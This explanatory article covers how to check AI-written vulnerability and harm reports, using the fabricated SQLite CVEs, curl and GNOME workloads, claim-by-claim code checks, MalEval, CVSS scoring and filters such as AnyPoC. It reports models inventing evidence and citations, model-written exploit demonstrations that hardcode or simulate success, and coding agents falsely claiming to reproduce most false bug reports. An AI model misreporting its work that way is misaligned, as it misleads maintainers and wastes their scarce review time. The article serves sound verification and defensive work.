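Berger explains the checks on six of the SQLite entries. The researchers downloaded the versions of SQLite that the advisories named, compared the claims with the code, then compiled the program and ran each supposed demonstration with a tool that detects memory errors. None triggered the claimed flaw. Some examples of what they found:

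| Claim in the advisory | What JFrog found |
|---|---|
| A function in version 3.41.0 reads memory after the program has released it | The function didn't exist until 2025, long after that version |
| The flaw is at lines 3555 and 3575 of a file | The file has 2,706 lines |
| Version 3.51.3 fixed the flaw | The file in question did not change in that version |

Some official ratings made these invented flaws look more credible. The US National Vulnerability Database rated three of the six critical, and Red Hat gave one of those the maximum score of 10 before lowering it to 7.6. Berger points out that no step in the process requires anyone to reproduce the bug. A high score may therefore reflect only how bad the flaw would be if the description were true.

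Richard Hipp, SQLite's lead developer, writes in *Fake CVEs against SQLite* (2026) that MITRE, which had issued the CVE numbers, did not try to contact the project. Coopersmith reports in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* (2026) that MITRE seems to have rejected the whole batch on the day JFrog published its analysis. If so, it may also have rejected the one entry that described a real bug.

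The evidence that a language model wrote the advisories is weaker than the evidence that they were false. JFrog relied partly on GPTZero, a tool for detecting AI-generated text, and such tools make mistakes. The figure of 54 out of 55 also doesn't show how often AI-written reports are invented, because JFrog chose this repository after its contents had raised suspicion.

SQLite also received useful AI-assisted bug reports in 2026, within a few months of the completely fabricated ones. According to Vivian Voss, a rush of AI-assisted reports followed the April release of version 3.53.0, and one of the subsequent updates consisted mostly of fixes for bugs found by AI.

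### The case for welcoming the reports

Catanzaro thinks complaints about slop are out of date and that acting on them is dangerous. He writes that there is "zero hope of maintaining quality software in 2026 without AI vulnerability scanning", and argues that if maintainers don't look for vulnerabilities, attackers with the same tools will. He accepts that AI-written reports are usually too long, often exaggerate severity and sometimes include fabricated evidence. But he says most reports are now pretty good, and that a maintainer can simply close a bad one.

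The numbers support much of this. GNOME issued CVE numbers for 13 vulnerabilities reported in 2023 and for 141 reported in the first nine months of 2026. Catanzaro considers AI the main cause of the increase, though maintainers have also become better at flagging security problems. In mid-November, Stenberg counted 81 vulnerabilities that curl had confirmed so far in 2026, nearly as many as its bounty programme produced in almost seven years.

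Some GNOME projects have banned AI-generated text even in bug reports. In *Please Do Not Ban AI-Assisted Issue Reports* (2026), Catanzaro gives an example of what such a ban excludes, a model's report that a function failed to release some memory after an error, with the file and lines named. The report was short, clear and easy to check, and he asks why anyone would refuse it. He also argues that a ban will keep away careful reporters but not careless ones, who won't read it.

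Stenberg now takes a similar view of the reports, though he once promised to ban and publicly ridicule people who submitted slop. When critics of AI tell him to "ignore the slop", he replies that the reports are typically accurate and that ignoring a real vulnerability because a model found it leaves users exposed.

One of Catanzaro's readers pointed out in reply that maintainers can't just accept good reports and dismiss bad ones, because they have to investigate a plausible report to learn which it is. Catanzaro answered that only one GNOME project, the image editor GIMP, was receiving a high volume of AI-generated reports, and that its developers weren't complaining because the reports were good. This is a reasonable defence of accepting the reports at GNOME's current volume, but it is less reassuring for busier projects. Catanzaro himself had asked to close GNOME's bounty because the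 reports overwhelmed him.

Maintainers can also be wrong when they dismiss a report. Catanzaro says he often decides a bug is no big deal and later finds he was wrong. Many of the reports that GNOME's bounty programme rejected had identified valid security problems. A developer of HAProxy, a program that distributes network traffic, commented on Stenberg's April post that a harmless old bug can become exploitable when combined with a new feature.

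Curl's verdicts warrant extra caution. Stenberg says he aims to reject more borderline vulnerabilities because the team can't cope with the number of reports. His stated test, whether a flaw hurts any users or existing applications, is sensible, but an overworked team has an obvious motive to answer no. Since late October, curl has handled low- and medium-severity reports in public, so outsiders can challenge its verdicts. Until more of them have done so, "just a bug" is best read as an informed opinion that could occasionally be wrong.

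### Minutes to write, hours to check

A person can produce a vulnerability report by typing a short prompt and copying the answer. In 2025, Stenberg estimated that each report to curl occupied three or four members of its security team for 30 minutes to three hours apiece, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl, so a single report of an invented crash could take up all of that time.

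At the low end of that estimate, maintainers spend at least 30 hours checking reports for each real vulnerability if 5% are confirmed, and about 10 hours if 15% are. Better reports should have saved a lot of time, but they also take longer to assess. Searching the code can quickly show that a function named in a report doesn't exist, but when a bug is real, someone has to work out who could exploit it and what they would gain. In his October slides, Stenberg put the time needed at "hours to days per issue".

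The number of reports has also grown. In *The pressure*, Stenberg describes receiving more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. For a real vulnerability, he has to verify the claim, judge its importance, write a fix, find out when the flaw first appeared and write a public advisory. In July, the curl team stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month to recover.

Companies that scan their own software face the same imbalance. Stenberg's slides include an example from the security company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At 30 minutes each, reviewing them would cost $128,000. The $128,000 is an estimate, and the company has an interest in making unfiltered scans look expensive. The actual cost could be much lower if many findings share a cause, as they did in GLib.

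Maintainers disagree about how much of this work the person submitting a report should do. Stenberg wants that person to write the first paragraph, explaining the problem and its consequences in a few sentences, and to include a working demonstration. He says someone who can't write that paragraph doesn't yet understand the flaw well enough to report it.

Catanzaro objects to making people rewrite AI-generated reports because rewriting a hundred could take months, and reporters might instead give up or publish the flaws elsewhere. But writing a few sentences at the top of each report would take far less time, and the reporter would have to understand the claim before asking a volunteer to spend hours on it.

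## Check each claim against the code

Anyone with the report and the software's code can do much of the checking that maintainers do, without running the program. The reader splits the report into single claims and, for each one, checks that the cited code or permission exists, reads what the code does, and checks whether the program can reach it. They then follow any data to its destination and compare the code's behaviour with the software's purpose. Someone who can't program can still separate the claims and search for the code or permissions the report cites, but will probably need help with the rest.

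### Split the report into single claims

The sentence "the app secretly records users and uploads the audio" contains at least three claims, and evidence for one doesn't support the others, so each needs its own check. In *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) had three models write forensic reports on two sets of Android phone data. They then split the six reports into 612 claims and compared each one with evidence that people had already reviewed. The evidence supported 424 claims and contradicted four. Another 163 were unsupported, four were overstated or incomplete, and the researchers excluded the remaining 17.

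The researchers had judged that the data from one of the phones contained no reportable facts. The models still made 65 claims about it, 38 of them unsupported. A single grade for each report would not have shown which sentences to delete. Checking each claim also applies to code audits, although these reports were about a phone's contents.

Splitting a report into claims can also introduce errors. *From Output Quality to Auditability* (2026) warns that an extracted claim can lose its context. "The app records audio when the user presses a button" might become "the app records audio", which is true but sounds worse. Each claim should keep its conditions, and a word like "secretly" needs to be checked separately.

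### Find what the report cites

Next, the reader can search the manifest for each permission named in the report and the code for each function, using the same version of the software that the model audited. This catches invented names, such as the nonexistent function in the crash report to curl. If the report gives no locations, the reader can ask the model for a file and line for each claim.

A failed search shows that the citation is wrong, but the claim may still be true. In the other case that Das and colleagues tested, all three models recovered all 27 facts that the evidence allowed them to report. Yet Gemini supplied only 168 of the 189 valid citations required, Qwen supplied 145 of 189, and Llama supplied none of the 135 required of it. A successful search proves even less, because the function may exist but have nothing to do with the harm.

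### Read what the cited code does

Function names and comments can mislead a model, so the reader needs to check the function's code. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in which a program uses a piece of memory after releasing it. According to a comment, one function removed an entry from a cache. The model took this to mean that the function released the entry's memory, but the function only removed a key from an index. The flaw was a few lines later, where the program released the memory and then used it in a log message. The model was right that the code was vulnerable, but a developer who trusted its explanation would have repaired the wrong line.

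Hu and colleagues had two security experts review such explanations from four models, covering 64 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions. They state in their abstract that about 60% of correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims, but their detailed results don't show how they reached that figure. In those results, 19% to 34% of each model's responses relied on unverifiable assumptions, such as ones about code the model had not seen. Sonnet 5 also cited outside facts, such as known vulnerabilities, in 44% of its responses, and 61% of these citations were wrong. The other three models hardly ever cited outside facts.

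Some evidence suggests that models describe code more reliably than this. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) checked 337 claims that one model made about the structure of short Python programs and found no errors. When the model audited C and C++ code, its statements about individual lines were almost always correct, and its mistakes were omissions and bad judgements. But false statements about the code were a common cause of the false alarms that Alexopoulos and colleagues examined. This check is therefore worth doing, but a report can pass it and still reach the wrong conclusion.

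The code needed to check a claim may be far from the line the report cites. *VulnSAGE* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a warning that nginx, a web server, might copy text too long for the space reserved for it. The tool that raised the warning treated the text as if it could be any length. But the text came from a fixed table whose longest entry took up 6 bytes, and the reserved space was 2,048 bytes. A reader who looked only at the reported line would have seen a copy operation and might have accepted the warning.

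Language models often report a flaw when they can't see the code that would show whether it exists. Hu and colleagues tested whether models could identify functions that fail to release a resource, such as an open file. The models flagged 75% of the functions with this flaw and 73% of those without it, partly because the release could happen outside the code they were given. A claim that an app "never asks for consent" or "never deletes recordings" can be wrong for the same reason, so the reader should find out whether the model had the whole app's code before accepting it.

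### Establish reachability

To find out whether the cited code can run, the reader looks for what calls the function, then what calls that, until they reach a screen, a button or a background event. This catches dead code, such as parts of a library that the developer never used. The path also shows what triggers the behaviour. A recording that starts when someone presses a button is much less worrying than one that starts on a timer.

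Finding no path to the code is only weak evidence that it never runs, because Android itself runs many functions that nothing in the app's code calls by name. *Call Graph Soundness in Android Static Analysis* (Samhi, Just and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an app that calls a function named "execute", which causes Android to run a different function, "doInBackground". Someone who searches the app for calls to "doInBackground" will find none and may wrongly conclude that it never runs.

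Samhi and colleagues measured how often automated tools make this kind of mistake. They ran 13 static analysis tools on 1,000 Android apps and compared the results with the functions that ran during five minutes of random input. On average, the tools missed 61% of the functions that ran. Malware authors can exploit this weakness. The Android malware Scylla starts its harmful code through Android's job scheduler, and only 4 of the 13 tools could trace a path to that code.

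### Follow the data

To show that software steals or leaks data, a report has to trace a path from the line that reads the data to the line that sends it. *Do Skill Descriptions Tell the Truth?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent skill that supposedly just reads files and runs a fixed analysis, but whose code also reads an API key and sends it to an outside address. To confirm this, a reader has to find the variables that carry the key from the line that reads it to the line that sends it. If no such path exists, the software may read a secret and contact a server without ever sending the secret.

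Language models can overlook connections between sensitive operations when they read source code. SkillScope, a tool built by He and colleagues, maps a skill's sensitive operations and the connections between them, then has GPT-5 compare the map with the skill's description. In a sample of 300 skills, 38 did something sensitive that their descriptions didn't cover. SkillScope missed 2 of the 38. GPT-5 missed 8 when it received the source code instead of the map, mostly because it overlooked connections.

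Across the study's 4,556 skills, SkillScope also missed 15 that did more than their descriptions covered. In 14 of these cases, its keyword search didn't recognise a less common way of doing something sensitive, such as contacting an online service through that service's own software library. A person who searches only for words like "http" could make the same mistake.

Even a complete trace of the data through the code ends at a server's address. The code may not show who runs that server, and it can't show what they do with the data.

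### Compare the behaviour with the purpose

The remaining check is whether the software's behaviour fits its description. A study by He and colleagues found that 9.4% of the skills did something sensitive beyond their descriptions. Another 24.3% only filled in details that their descriptions left out, such as saving a report to a particular folder. A model that treats every undisclosed detail as deception will therefore raise many false alarms.

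Behaviour that exceeds a skill's description isn't necessarily malicious. Of the 413 such skills that SkillScope caught, 212 used credentials and sent them to an outside service without disclosing it. That could be theft or an ordinary login that the author forgot to mention, but He and colleagues don't try to determine intent. *SkillConsist* (2026) counts the opposite mismatch, where a skill's description promises something that its code doesn't do.

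A mismatch may also have no effect when the software runs. In *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) confirmed 1,182 inconsistencies in 575 skills, then built 49 tasks that each depended on one inconsistency. The agents read the skill in 97% of runs, but the inconsistency led them to fail in only 12% to 30% of runs, depending on the model. Although the study concerned reliability rather than security, it shows why a list of mismatches is a poor measure of risk.

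Sometimes the explanation for suspicious behaviour lies outside the files that the model audited. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) took a random sample of skills that two scanners, including Cisco's, had both flagged as high risk. They had a language model compare each skill with the documentation and code of the GitHub project that contained it. Of 2,887 pairs of skills and projects, only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious.

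This is good evidence that a project's purpose can explain many warnings, but 0.52% probably underestimates the share of flagged skills that are dangerous. A skill counted among the 15 only if it matched a project that itself looked suspicious, so a malicious skill hidden in an innocent project would be missed. The model read at most three code files from each project and 100 lines of each file. The researchers also left out skills from ClawHub, where attackers have run several large campaigns, because those skills had no GitHub project to consult.

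Two researchers reviewed 18 of the projects by hand and judged all of them harmless. With a sample this small, the share of malicious projects could still be as high as about 18%. Holzbauer and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can also write documentation that makes harmful code look normal.

### MalEval, a formal version of the procedure

In *Is "Knowing It's Malicious" Enough?*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2026) built MalEval, a test that applies several of these checks to reports written by language models. It contains 230 malicious Android apps, paired with reports by analysts at security companies, and 25 harmless apps that stand in for false alarms from a malware detector.

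MalEval first identifies which of an app's functions are reachable. The model being tested summarises each reachable function, using the functions that call it and those it calls as context, and rates its sensitivity. The model then receives up to 300 of its summaries, most sensitive functions first, and writes a report.

Every piece of evidence in that report must be a triplet of an action, an asset and a target. For example, (SEND, CALL_LOGS, C2_SERVER) means that the app sends call logs to a command-and-control server, which an attacker uses to direct malware. The model must choose from fixed lists of 16 actions, 20 assets and 13 targets, and name the functions that support each triplet. It then groups the triplets into behaviours, such as privacy theft, and decides whether the app is malicious.

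One score measures whether the cited functions exist in the material that the model received. Another measures whether they support the claim, as judged by three other language models. A third, an F1 score, compares the triplets with the analysts' reports by giving each pair of triplets a match score:

match = 0.6 × action + 0.3 × asset + 0.1 × target

Each term is 1 if that part agrees and 0 if it doesn't, and a total of at least 0.8 counts as a match. The action and asset alone give 0.9, so a triplet can match even if its target is wrong. This is a serious weakness for checking harm claims, because "sends recordings to the user's backup" and "sends recordings to an attacker" differ only in the target.

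| Model | Cited functions exist | Functions support the claim | Agreement with analysts (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69% | 58% | 0.07 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 93% | 78% | 0.12 |
| Qwen3 32B | 87% | 83% | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | 87% | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78% | 69% | 0.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 92% | 0.24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89% | 87% | 0.30 |

Most of the models usually cited real functions that were somewhat relevant to the claim, but their evidence rarely matched the analysts'. A report can therefore pass the search for cited functions and still miss what makes an app dangerous. The models' errors may not explain all of the disagreement, because many of the analysts' reports describe a whole family of malware, and a particular app may not do everything its family's report describes.

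### How the models treated harmless apps

The 25 harmless apps provide the most direct evidence about overstatement. The seven models dismissed between 36% and 88% of these false alarms, so even the best model classified about one in eight harmless apps as malicious. Zheng and colleagues also repeated the test without information about which functions call each other, and with added metadata such as the app's package name, version and signing details. The table shows the share of false alarms that six of the models dismissed.

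| Model | Standard test | Without call information | With metadata |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% | 33% | 68% |
| Qwen3 32B | 46% | 42% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 38% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 59% | 46% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60% | 50% | 91% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 88% | 76% | 100% |

Without call information, all seven models dismissed fewer false alarms, which fits the other evidence that a function looks more suspicious in isolation. Metadata helped most of the models in the table, in some cases a great deal, but it barely improved the accuracy of their evidence. The models may have rated apps as safer because of their apparent identity, without analyzing their code any better. That would be risky, because malware authors can choose an innocent-looking package name.

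The test included only 25 harmless apps, so each one shifts a model's score by about four percentage points. The 95% interval is roughly 20–55% for GPT-4o-mini's standard score and 70–96% for Claude's. The researchers also chose the apps because they were recent, not because a detector had flagged them, so a detector's actual false alarms might be harder to dismiss.

The fixed vocabulary may have biased the models toward accusations. Zheng and colleagues drew it from malware reports, and its targets include a command-and-control server and an advertising network but not a developer's own server or a user's backup. A model describing an ordinary upload therefore had to leave the destination blank or choose a misleading label. The researchers didn't test whether this affected the verdicts.

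They also reviewed 350 reports by hand to find why models failed. Unsupported extrapolation, in which a model infers malicious behaviour from weak evidence, made up 2.59% of the failures. Missing the decisive evidence and assigning the wrong category of malware each made up about 35%.

The low figure for extrapolation may understate the problem, because all 350 reports were about malware. A model that tends to interpret code as malicious will usually reach the right verdict on malware, so its weak reasoning may not show up as a failure. On a harmless app, the same tendency produces a false accusation. The paper's example of unsupported extrapolation comes from a harmless app. The model treated Android's standard scheduler for background jobs as a way for attackers to control the phone, and it treated foreground services as evidence of hidden activity, even though a foreground service has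 to show the user a notification.

The seven models date from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them, so the exact rates are probably out of date. But tests by Yang, Ying and colleagues show that newer models such as GPT-5.4 can still flag many harmless agent skills.

### Use another model as the checker

The evidence suggests that asking a second language model to check a whole report at once works badly. Hu and colleagues built a system, VERA, that makes a model record its reasoning in separate fields, then checks most of these with ordinary code. In 87% of the cases where those checks found an error, a language model that reviewed a free-form explanation found nothing wrong. The comparison is imperfect because the two methods examined explanations in different formats. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (2026) suggests that the report itself may also bias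 the model that judges it.

Checking one claim at a time seems to work better. Liu and Gao gave models code to audit along with notes from an analysis tool, some of them deliberately false. False assurances, such as a note that a missing safety check was present, lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models tended to look for the supposedly missing check and find it. They then had a model verify each note in a separate request and showed it which notes had failed. This raised accuracy by 12 percentage points when the notes contained false assurances. A second model improved by about half as much, which could have been due to chance.

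This result is also a reason to check reassuring claims as carefully as alarming ones. A model may be less likely to check the claim "the app sends nothing to outside servers" than the claim "the app steals recordings".

VulnSAGE, a system by Chen and colleagues, requires the model to cite the relationships in the code that its interpretation depends on, such as which object a function receives. Ordinary program analysis then checks whether those relationships exist. If the interpretation lacks support, the verdict is "uncertain". On 187 warnings about C and C++ code, VulnSAGE rejected 89 of 97 false alarms and kept 85 of 90 real defects. Without the citation check, it accepted 14 false alarms in one set of warnings, up from 4.

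Someone without such a system can give a second model one claim and the relevant code, ask for the exact lines that support or contradict the claim, and allow "cannot tell" as an answer. They, or a programmer they trust, should then look up those lines in the code, because the second model can invent evidence too.

### The voice-memo app, checked

An auditor can now check the sentence about the hypothetical voice-memo app, which "can secretly record conversations and track users, enabling stalking". Suppose the code contains the following:

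- The only call that starts a recording is in the function that runs when the user presses a visible "Record" button.
- The app reads the phone's location once, when the user saves a memo, and attaches it to that memo as a label.
- The only upload code sends saved memos to a backup account that belongs to the user and that the user has connected to the app.

The auditor also searches the app's libraries and finds no other use of the microphone, location or network, and no code that downloads more code. The table gives a verdict on each part of the sentence. "Unsupported" means the auditor found no evidence for a claim, and "contradicted" means the code is incompatible with it.

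| Part of the sentence | What the code shows | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "can … record conversations" | The app has the permission and a working path from the button to the recorder | Supported |
| "secretly" | Recording starts only when the user presses a visible button | Contradicted |
| "track users" | The app reads one position per memo and has no code to follow the user between memos | Unsupported |
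| "enabling stalking" | Nothing about who else can open the phone or the backup account | Not decidable from code |

The verdict on "secretly" assumes the word means "without the phone user's knowledge." The user could still record other people in the room without telling them, and the code can't show whether those people agreed. The verdict also depends on the auditor having found every path to the recorder. If the developer had scrambled the code or the app could download more code, "unsupported" would be the safer verdict.

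"Track users" is unsupported rather than contradicted, because someone who records a labelled memo every day gradually creates a list of places they have been. This isn't tracking in the usual sense, but anyone who could open the memos could read that list.

Whether the app helps a stalker depends mostly on whether they have access to the phone or the backup account. A partner who knows the account's password could listen to the memos and see where the user made them, but someone without access to either would gain nothing from this code. The auditor would have to ask the user who has access.

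The check also showed that the app copies each memo to the backup account with its location attached, which the model's sentence left out. A user who thinks the backup contains only sound may not realise that it includes locations too.

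## Test the preconditions, the behaviour and the severity

Reading the voice-memo app's code could not show who has access to the phone or the backup account, because such preconditions lie outside the code. Reading code also can't confirm that an app behaves as the code suggests, or show how serious a real flaw is. An auditor has to investigate the preconditions, the behaviour and the severity separately.

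### Preconditions that nobody has established

Some reports assume an earlier breach and then blame the software for the result. The developer defnull (2026) gives several examples of submitted reports in *Fabricated conditions in AI security reports*. One concerned a web application that lets visitors download anything in a public folder. The report warned that if the folder contained a link to a system file on the server, visitors could read that file. This is true, but somebody would first have to put the link there, and the report did not explain how an attacker could do so.

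Another example concerned signed cookies. A website can store data about a visitor in a cookie, a small file in the visitor's browser, and sign it with a secret key. When the browser sends the cookie back, the server checks the signature to confirm that nobody has altered the data. In this case, the server then decoded the data with cPickle, a Python tool that can run commands hidden in that data. According to the report, if the signing key leaked, an attacker could use a malicious cookie to run code on the server.

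To assess this claim, a reader can first list what the attacker must already have. Anyone can send the website a cookie, but only someone with the signing key can make the server accept a forged one. The reader can then set aside whatever lies outside the threat model. The website's operator is supposed to keep the key secret, and nothing in the report suggests that the decoding code leaks it. Someone who stole the key could forge cookies whatever tool the server used to decode them, and on many websites could log in as any user. The remaining finding is that someone who has already stolen the key can also run code on the server.

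This is much less alarming than "attackers can take over the server", but it is still a concern. defnull makes an exception for a real bug that drastically increases the impact of another common flaw. Developers should fix such a bug, though an ordinary public bug report is usually enough. The cookie finding nearly fits this exception, because developers sometimes publish secret keys by accident, and a safer data format would limit the damage. But decoding data that only the key's owner can sign is arguably a risky design choice rather than a bug, and defnull lists it among the fabricated cases.

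The verdict would be different if the server accepted unsigned data. *Ulysses* (Oke, Kotalwar and colleagues, 2026) describes a test website that uses the same kind of tool to decode whatever a visitor sends. The paper's system sent the site a malicious message, and the server ran the command in it. The attack required no stolen key. A reader can't tell which of these situations applies from a report that only says "the server uses pickle on cookie data".

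In defnull's experience, models invent preconditions most often when someone asks them to find vulnerabilities in software that has no obvious ones. Readers can test each precondition by asking for a realistic account of how it could arise, whether by accident or through an attacker's actions. Without one, they shouldn't assume the precondition holds.

This rule needs care when the feared attacker is a partner. In many homes, a partner knows the passcode and can use the unlocked phone, so a partner's access to the backup account is a realistic precondition for the voice-memo app. A company's security team might still dismiss access to the passcode and phone as an earlier breach that has nothing to do with the app.

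### Running the software

To see what an app does, an auditor needs a device with nothing valuable on it. A spare phone is better than an emulator, a program that imitates a phone on a computer, because some malware does nothing harmful when it detects an emulator. The auditor sets up a new account and adds decoys, such as invented contacts and distinctive photos, which are easy to recognise if they turn up in network traffic. For an agent skill, the auditor can use an isolated virtual machine that contains fake passwords and API keys.

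The auditor then logs the app's calls to sensitive functions. Tools such as Frida can record when a running app calls chosen functions and with what data. Someone who doesn't know how to use Frida can check the privacy dashboard on recent Android phones, which at least shows when an app used the microphone or location.

To capture traffic, the auditor routes the phone's connection through a proxy, a program that records what passes between the phone and the internet. Most traffic is encrypted, so the proxy needs a certificate that the app accepts in order to decrypt it. Since Android 7, apps have by default rejected certificates that the user adds, so the auditor may need to modify the phone or the app. Even without decryption, a capture shows which servers the phone contacted, when, and roughly how much it sent.

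To test the voice-memo app, the auditor might leave the phone idle overnight, then record one memo of known length, save it and let the app back it up. Judging from the code, the log should show microphone use only while the auditor was recording, and the only large upload should go to the backup account. This upload also tests the equipment, because if the auditor can't find it in the captured traffic, they would probably have missed a secret upload too.

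A test that finds no misbehaviour is harder to interpret than one that finds some. If an app secretly recorded in a random 10% of sessions, the chance of seeing no recording in 30 sessions would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. Thirty sessions without a recording are therefore good evidence against misbehaviour that common, but an app that recorded in 1% of sessions would pass the same test about three times in four.

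Even this calculation assumes that the misbehaviour happens at random. A developer who wants to avoid detection can make the app wait a week, act only in one country or do nothing until a server sends a command. More sessions of the same kind would not reveal this. The auditor has to search the code for conditions such as dates or locations and recreate them, for instance by changing the phone's clock. If the app waits for a command from someone else's server, the auditor may be able to imitate the command, but otherwise the test can't rule out the behaviour.

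### What a proof of concept must demonstrate

A proof of concept for a vulnerability should show that an attacker can cause harm under realistic conditions, not just that something can crash. One report that defnull received claimed that malformed text could shut down a service. The demonstration called an internal function directly, bypassing the safeguards that usually surround it. This showed that the function fails on bad input, but an outside attacker can't call the function directly and would have to get the input past those safeguards first.

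*From Runnable to Verifiable* (Chen, 2026) reports a similar problem in a demonstration of a known flaw in OpenSSL, the encryption library. In the real attack, a malformed message arrives over the network. The demonstration instead called an OpenSSL function without a value it requires, which crashes any version of the library, including the one that fixed the flaw. A comment in the code described this as simulating the vulnerability.

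That demonstration was one of 102 test cases published with research on reproducing known vulnerabilities automatically. Chen ran them all and then checked the ones that appeared to work. In 30 cases, Chen could compare the result with a version of the software meant to contain the fix, and 20 demonstrations still reported success on that version. The figure of 20 could be too high, because some "fixed" versions relied on outdated download sources and may have lacked the fix. In a separate check, 7 of 19 demonstrations reported success even on harmless input.

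The tests could also miss a real attack. In a demonstration of the Log4j flaw, the malicious code ran, but the script reported failure because it checked for a file that nothing had created. A script's final success or failure message therefore needs checking too.

These examples suggest that a convincing proof of concept should do the following:

- It starts where a real attacker would, such as a public web page or an incoming file, and gives the attacker only the access that the threat model allows.
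- It produces a harmful effect, such as revealing another user's data, in the real program rather than an imitation of it.
- It doesn't produce the same effect when the input is harmless.
- If a fixed version exists, it stops working there.

*AnyPoC* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies similar standards. It rejects demonstrations that only mimic the software, and those that use internal functions or an unrealistic setup when the bug could be triggered in normal use. *PoC-Gym* (2026) found the first problem in attacks that language models wrote for 20 known vulnerabilities. Many appeared to work but had hardcoded the result or simulated the flaw. To detect this, the researchers had to trace which lines of the real program ran.

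A flaw may be real even if nobody has produced a working demonstration. The tester may lack the right hardware or may not have found the right input yet. When nobody can run a test, *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* recommends stating which conditions are unresolved and keeping the conclusion cautious.

### What a severity score measures

Many reports grade vulnerabilities with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. A score of 9 or more is critical, 7 to 8.9 is high, 4 to 6.9 is medium and anything below 4 is low. The base score combines how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw with how much that would harm the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. It doesn't include the probability that anyone will attack.

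The signed-cookie finding shows how a precondition affects the score. In CVSS 3.1, a widely used version, the score for a flaw like this is the sum of two numbers, rounded up to one decimal place:

exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A))

C, I and A stand for the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0.56 when the damage is high, as it is when an attacker can run code on the server, so the impact is 5.87. The attack works over the internet (0.85) and requires no account (0.85) and no action by another user (0.85). Ignoring the signing key gives a low attack complexity (0.77), while counting it gives a high one (0.44) because the attacker must first obtain a secret.

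| Version of the finding | Exploitability | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any visitor can run code on the server | 3.89 | 5.87 | 9.8 (critical) |
| Someone who has stolen the signing key can run code on the server | 2.22 | 5.87 | 8.1 (high) |

The score falls by less than two points, even though the attack now requires a stolen secret, when before any visitor could carry it out. In CVSS 4.0, the newer version, the same change lowers the base score only from 9.3 to 9.2. CVSS has no way to record whether one website in ten or one in a million has leaked its key, so a report with a corrected score still needs to state the precondition in words.

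Other preconditions change the score more. If anyone could read the notes folder from the first section over the internet, the flaw would score 7.5 under CVSS 3.1. It scores only 5.5 because the attacker needs a hostile app that the user has installed on the same phone.

CVSS 4.0 also lets the scorer record what is known about attacks, in a field called exploit maturity. "Attacked" means someone has reported attempts to exploit the flaw, or tools exist that make exploiting it easy. "Proof-of-Concept" means a demonstration is public but no attacks are known, and "Unreported" means neither is known. If the scorer leaves the field blank, the score is calculated as if the value were "Attacked", the worst case. A high score on a new finding may therefore reflect missing information instead of evidence of attacks.

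The American cybersecurity agency CISA chooses flaws for its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue based on exploitation rather than severity. Each flaw must have a CVE number, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy such as an update. A public proof of concept is not enough. The catalogue can therefore include a medium-severity flaw that criminals are using and omit a critical one.

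A listing is strong evidence that a flaw is dangerous, but an unlisted flaw can be dangerous too, because it may have been found only last week or attackers may be using it unnoticed. The catalogue also covers vulnerabilities, not malicious apps, so it can't help a reader decide whether the voice-memo app is spyware.

Severity scores and attacks can also follow different trends. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 300,000 public vulnerability records. The number of vulnerabilities disclosed more than doubled in 2026, and a growing share were rated high or critical, but the time from disclosure to attack did not change noticeably. A surge in high scores is therefore not evidence that attackers have become faster. The ratings were not necessarily inflated, though, because people were also reporting more severe bugs that had survived in widely used code for a decade or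 more.

### Filtering findings automatically

Checking preconditions, running software and rescoring findings takes a lot of time, so several teams have tried to automate the work. Asking a language model to judge the evidence is quicker but unreliable. In *Generating Proof-of-Vulnerability Tests to Help Enhance the Security of Complex Software* (2026), models judged whether tests demonstrated a vulnerability, with an accuracy of 68% to 79% at best. The researchers decided that the tests still needed to be checked by hand.

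Letting a model run the software doesn't solve the problem if the same model decides whether it succeeded. Zhao and colleagues gave two coding agents 192 bug reports, half of them true and half false. The agents had to produce a working demonstration of each bug or say that they couldn't. Claude Code claimed success on 92 of the 96 false reports and Codex on 82.

In AnyPoC, the researchers' own system, one agent checks the report's facts, another writes and runs the demonstration, and a third reruns it in a fresh environment without seeing the second agent's reasoning. The third agent also judges whether a real user or attacker could create the same conditions. The table compares AnyPoC with the ordinary agents when both use the same models.

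| System | False reports rejected (of 96) | True reports demonstrated (of 96) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 4 | 43 |
| AnyPoC with Claude Code | 82 | 62 |
| Codex | 14 | 47 |
| AnyPoC with Codex | 92 | 61 |

AnyPoC was better at both tasks, for about twice the price. The comparison favours it somewhat, because the researchers chose half of the false reports from those that AnyPoC had already rejected. But it also did well on the other half, which came from public bug trackers. Its main weakness is that it failed to demonstrate about a third of the true bugs, so a reader shouldn't dismiss a finding only because a filter like this discarded it.

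Ulysses, a system by Oke and colleagues, uses ordinary software instead of a language model to check whether an attack worked. It plants random secrets in a copy of the target website, for example in a file that visitors shouldn't be able to read. To prove that it can read protected files, the attacking agent has to submit the planted secret. Success is very hard to fake because the agent doesn't know the secrets and can't access the server's files directly. Ulysses produced verified attacks for 10 of 25 published vulnerabilities in real web applications. The flaws were already public, so the other 15 results are better read as failures to demonstrate a flaw than as false alarms.

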